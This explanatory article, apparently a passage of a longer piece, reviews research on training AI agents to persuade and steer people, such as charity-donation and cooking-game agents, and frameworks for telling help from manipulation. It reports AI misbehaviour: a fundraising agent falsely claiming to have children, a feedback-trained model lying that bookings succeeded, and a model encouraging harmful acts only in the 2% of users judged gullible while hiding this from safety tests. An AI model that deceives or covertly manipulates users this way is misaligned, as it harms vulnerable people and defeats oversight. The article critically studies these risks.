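During a conversation, GPT-4 starts by drafting a strategy. In the researchers' example, a donor has called donations a waste of money, and GPT-4 plans to talk about the charity's achievements. A language model then generates two good outcomes and two bad ones, and the network estimates the likelihood of each. It estimates a likelihood of 0.11 that the donor becomes curious and 0.58 that the donor stays unconvinced. After receiving these estimates, GPT-4 changes its plan and uses financial reports to address the donor's distrust.

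With this advice, GPT-4 collected an average of $0.87 over 100 test conversations, compared with $0.54 when it only reasoned before each reply. The best search method, which ran 30 simulations before choosing what to do, averaged $0.78. With five simulations, which took about as much computing as the advice, it averaged $0.52. When the network gave GPT-4 only one number for the chance of success, the average fell to $0.53. GPT-4 apparently needed information about what might go wrong to improve its plan.

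GPT-3.5 played every donor, with a prompt to be skeptical of charities. Hong and colleagues chose simulated donors because the amounts real people give are so noisy. But the network had learned from thousands of conversations with GPT-3.5 as the donor, an advantage that might not carry over to people. In the 2024 experiment, a lead of 21 cents in simulation came with a lead of only 5 cents among people. The adviser's 9-cent lead over the best search method is weak evidence that it would raise more from real donors.

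### Newer models

The 2023 comparison with GPT-3.5 is now dated, and researchers train agents much larger than GPT-2 on whole conversations. In *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, a project with Levine and ByteDance, Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a critic that describes likely outcomes in words, and trained the agent on replies improved with the critic's help. Their model with 32 billion parameters won 32.1% of games of 20 Questions, while prompted GPT-5 won 30.2%. On customer service tasks for an online shop, their model scored 0.56 and GPT-5 scored 0.44. GPT-5 also answered the questions in the game and played the customers.

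In the donation task, training can now make a fairly small model perform about as well as a much larger one. In *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 14 billion parameters by having it practice on simulated donors. Their simulator tracks each donor's beliefs, desires and intentions, and limits how much one message can change them. This is meant to keep the donors from agreeing to everything or refusing whatever the agent tries. The trained model won a commitment to donate in 46% of 100 test conversations, compared with 39% for the same model with only a prompt. GPT-5.5 reached 45% with a plain prompt, and none of the more elaborate planning methods that the researchers tried with it did better.

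The test donors came from the same simulator as the practice donors. Ma and colleagues also had five people compare transcripts, and these people found the trained model more persuasive than GPT-5.5 under three different setups. But they were judging appeals made to somebody else and didn't have to decide whether to give away their own money.

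## When is steering a person help, and when is it manipulation?

At the end of the cooking-game paper, Hong and colleagues call influence "a double-edged sword". An agent that knows more than its partner can act as a coach, but one that has the wrong goal or misunderstands the situation will steer people toward worse results. Their example is recommender systems, which they blame for wasted time on social media and for polarization. The cooking agent does not have what they call "proper uncertainty". They consider giving agents this uncertainty a crucial next step, because human values and preferences are what agents most often don't know.

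In the 2024 persuasion paper, Hong and colleagues accept that superhuman persuasion could do harm and that their method carries a risk of dual use. They point out that they chose "relatively benign tasks", emotional support and raising money for children. That choice limits the harm these agents can do, but it does little to limit how others could use the method. The training goal is set by a score attached to each conversation, so a salesperson could train an agent to sell by scoring conversations differently.

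In a Science News Explores article on the cooking-game study, outside researcher Emma Brunskill of Stanford suggested that such an agent could use health-app data to help people reach their goals when they don't know the best way, or coax them to give more to charity. She also warned that recommender systems can push people to buy more or watch more TV. The goal is the person's own in the health example and the company's in the shopping example, but it is less clear whose goal the charity example serves.

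Micah Carroll, a Berkeley researcher who helped create the research version of Overcooked, worried more about how an agent influences people. Blocking a partner's path may be fine in a game, he said, but an agent that blocked people's access to places or information could be dangerous even if it was trying to help. He added that people still have no good way to tell an AI which kinds of influence they accept. Someone might accept an AI arguing for a strategy, for example, but not forcing it on them.

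### Four ways to change what someone does

There is no agreed definition of manipulation to apply here. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, reviewed the existing ones and found that they draw on four ideas:

- **Incentive:** changing the person would increase the system's reward.
- **Intent:** the system acts on that incentive systematically, through something like planning, and not by accident.
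- **Covertness:** the person doesn't know how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** the person ends up worse off than they would have been otherwise.

They distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion by its covertness. When a person knows about the influence, it is persuasion if they willingly go along with it and coercion if they don't agree. Deception, which aims to make someone believe something false, is one kind of manipulation, but a person can also manipulate someone with true statements. For example, somebody who wants you to miss a flight can tell you about recent plane crashes.

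Hong and colleagues' agents all earn reward through what people do, so looking at incentives does little to separate help from manipulation. The table breaks covertness and harm into more concrete questions and applies them to four cases. The last row is a judgment, because Hong and colleagues report no survey of whether people approved of the influence.

| | Putting a plate within reach | Blocking the onions | Asking a traveler's budget | "I have children of my own" |
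|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the goal? | The researchers | The researchers | The researchers, but the traveler shares it | The researchers |
| Does the person know the goal? | Partly: points, but not the bonus | Partly: points, but not the bonus | Yes | Yes |
| Does the agent remove options? | No | Yes, for a while | No | No |
| Does it say anything false? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Would the person approve afterwards? | Probably | Perhaps, after hearing the rule | Probably | Doubtful |

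Placing the plate is covert, since the partner doesn't know why it is there, but few players would mind, because they want points too and can leave the plate where it is. So covertness alone is a poor test of manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues think it is probably necessary for manipulation, but they leave open which facts a person has to be unaware of.

Blocking the onions serves the same kind of goal but takes away a choice. By their distinction, it is closer to coercion than to manipulation, because the partner can see the agent standing in the way and hasn't agreed to it. But if the partner thinks the agent is just stuck, they don't know it is influencing them, so the blocking is also partly manipulation.

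Asking about a budget helps the traveler because the agent is rewarded for finding something the traveler likes. An agent that earned a commission could ask the same question to find out how much it could charge. The traveler can't tell from the question which kind of agent is asking, and would need to know what the agent is rewarded for.

The donation agent is the most open about its goal and the only one of the four to say something false. In the example, a person declines to hear more because they have little time and their own children to worry about. The agent replies that it respects this, says it has children too and that it hurts to see them suffer, and then brings up children dying of cholera. Hong and colleagues present the exchange as evidence that the agent can adapt, since it made an emotional appeal to this person and a logical one to someone else. They don't comment on its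 false claim to have children.

The agent may have picked up the line by imitation, since its training data began with conversations between people, and a human fundraiser could have said it truthfully. But the reward counted only donations, so training did not penalize falsehoods that raised them. Hong and colleagues suggest combining their method with information retrieval to keep a persuasive agent's arguments factually correct. That would help with claims about how the charity spends its money, but looking up facts about the charity would not catch a false claim the agent makes about itself.

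Participants in the user study were there to rate several agents, so they probably knew they weren't talking to a parent, but someone who received the same message from a stranger online might not realize this.

### Mistakes and preferences

The cooking agent had no way to tell its partner that tomato soups were worth double. If two people could talk, it would be strange for one to make that point by silently standing in front of the onions to block them. The experiment therefore shows what an agent can do when it can't explain itself, but not whether blocking would be worthwhile if it could. Even an agent that could talk would choose whichever scored more, explaining or blocking, unless its designers ruled out blocking or penalized it.

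Hong and colleagues justify influencing people by arguing that people often act suboptimally, which in practice means that they earn less of the reward the designer chose. This is reasonable in the game, because the players were there to score points and the researchers had hidden a rule that any of them would have wanted to know. In a real kitchen, you couldn't tell from a recording whether somebody who keeps chopping tomatoes hasn't realized that the main course needs plating or just enjoys making salad.

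The argument is weakest for donations, because a person who kept the whole $2 had not necessarily made a mistake. The person with children to worry about gave that as a reason for saying no, and the agent used it to begin its next appeal.

A simple example with invented numbers shows how uncertainty about preferences could help. Suppose that an agent sees its partner heading for the onions. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the partner doesn't know about the bonus, and a 20% chance that the partner can't eat tomatoes. Blocking the onions gains 20 points in the first case and does harm worth 100 points in the second. On average, blocking is worth

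$$0.8 \times 20 - 0.2 \times 100 = -4$$

so the agent should stay out of the way. If it can ask first, at a cost of one point, it can steer only the partner who would benefit, and the average rises to 0.8 × 20 − 1 = 15. This is the same reason that a travel agent should ask what a customer likes before recommending anything. But the designers have to include the possibility that the partner can't eat tomatoes. An agent whose reward counts only soups will treat every refusal as an error to correct.

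### When influence changes what people want

Asking works if the person has a settled preference to report. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote, Dragan and colleagues (2024) consider what happens when the agent can change that preference.

In one of their examples, Bob doesn't want a recommender system to show him conspiracy theories. By his present standards, the first one is worth −100. But it turns him into a believer, and by a believer's standards each further one is worth 100. Write θ for a person's state of mind, including their preferences and beliefs, and R_θ for how they rate an outcome in that state. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them maximizes

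$$\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

Over three recommendations, that comes to −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Whenever the system can look more than two steps ahead, its best strategy is to convert Bob and keep him converted. Asking Bob afterwards wouldn't reveal a problem, because by then he approves.

This weakens the case for using people's approval afterwards as a test of manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues had suggested asking people what they want beforehand, such as how much time they want to spend on a platform next month, and asking again after they have changed. At least the first answer is given before the influence.

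Relying only on the first answer also causes problems. If Bob is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories and try to win him back if he later loses interest. A therapy chatbot that served a user's initial preferences could encourage unhealthy thoughts that the user would otherwise have come to question.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and conclude that all of them either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious. The most cautious, which they propose themselves, requires the agent's policy π to be at least as good as doing nothing, by the standards of every state of mind that the person could reach:

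$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta$$

EU_θ is the total reward expected from a policy, as judged in state of mind θ, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Passing a plate meets this condition if the player wants points throughout. The researchers cite the cooking-game paper as an example of beneficial influence in a setting where it is clear what counts as best. Asking for money fails the condition if the person would have preferred, before the conversation, to keep it, even if every word of the appeal is true. Most people accept honest fundraising, so the condition is too strict as a general definition of acceptable influence. The researchers acknowledge that in many settings only doing nothing would satisfy it. To allow any other influence in those settings, somebody has to make a moral judgment about which changes are legitimate.

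Their analysis is also relevant to training agents for the outcome of a whole conversation. An agent that plans further ahead has time to make up for what it loses at first by changing somebody, as with Bob. But short-sighted systems can be harmful too. Clickbait brings immediate reward, and only a system that looks further ahead can learn that clickbait erodes the user's trust. So shortening the planning horizon doesn't reliably prevent manipulation.

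### Targeting 2% of users

Dragan also co-wrote *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which reports an experiment on how manipulation can emerge in training. The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. It talked with simulated users, who gave its replies a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained it on these ratings and repeated the process several times.

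In one setting, users asked the model to book something, but the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, because users disliked hearing about errors. Levine's help-desk example has the same weakness, because the company can observe only whether the customer believes the problem is solved.

In another setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. At first, all the users rewarded the model for encouraging them, and it learned to do so. Since most real people would not respond this way, the researchers reduced the share who did to 2%. The researchers described these users to the model as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in the 2% while giving everyone else appropriate advice.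 It could still tell the two groups apart when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

Hong and colleagues' agents similarly infer something hidden about a person, such as a plan or a budget, and choose what works for that person. Here, the reward encouraged using that ability against the most vulnerable users.

The researchers tried two main remedies. First, they mixed standard safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total, but this reduced the harmful behavior only a little, although the model scored better on safety tests. They then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about bookings and instead talked users out of making them, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also failed to reveal the harmful behavior. When only 2% of users were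 vulnerable, the trained therapy model scored the same on these tests as the original.

When the researchers had a trained therapy model write out its reasoning, the written reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They caution that such reasoning may not reflect how the model produced its reply. Even so, this result is a reason not to accept a system's stated good intentions as evidence that its influence is benign.

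Language models played all the users, and the researchers' prompts determined what those users liked. The experiment therefore shows that training can find users who reward this behavior even if they are a small minority, but not how many real people would reward it.

### Persuasion by current models

Recent models can raise money effectively without the specialized training that Hong and colleagues developed. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers in conversations about Save the Children, the charity in the 2024 donation task. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the charity. The researchers prompted the model to give concrete facts about what donations achieve and did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

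Participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had chatted about a neutral topic, those who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more on average, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 7 pence more. The study had 2,888 participants, so its evidence is much stronger than that of the 2024 study, which had 15 users. But when the researchers offered participants a new £1 about four and a half months later, they could not detect an effect from either kind of conversation.

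In separate experiments on political issues, AI models were also more persuasive than elite debaters. The models averaged 294 words per message and the debaters 54. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and message length, the models did no better than debaters who had practiced against the AI. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of its persuasiveness than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

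This makes it hard to rely on the listener to catch dishonesty. Optimizing for persuasion can also make an agent less honest. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models with almost 77,000 participants. Additional training made models up to 51% more persuasive and prompting up to 27%, and where these methods increased persuasion, they also made the models less accurate. The donation agent's invented children fit this pattern, although a single example can't show that training for donations caused the agent to invent them.

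Google DeepMind, where Dragan heads AI safety and alignment, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets out capabilities the company considers dangerous enough to require extra safeguards. The new entry covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, causing harm on a severe scale. A fundraising agent that lies about having children would fall well below that threshold.
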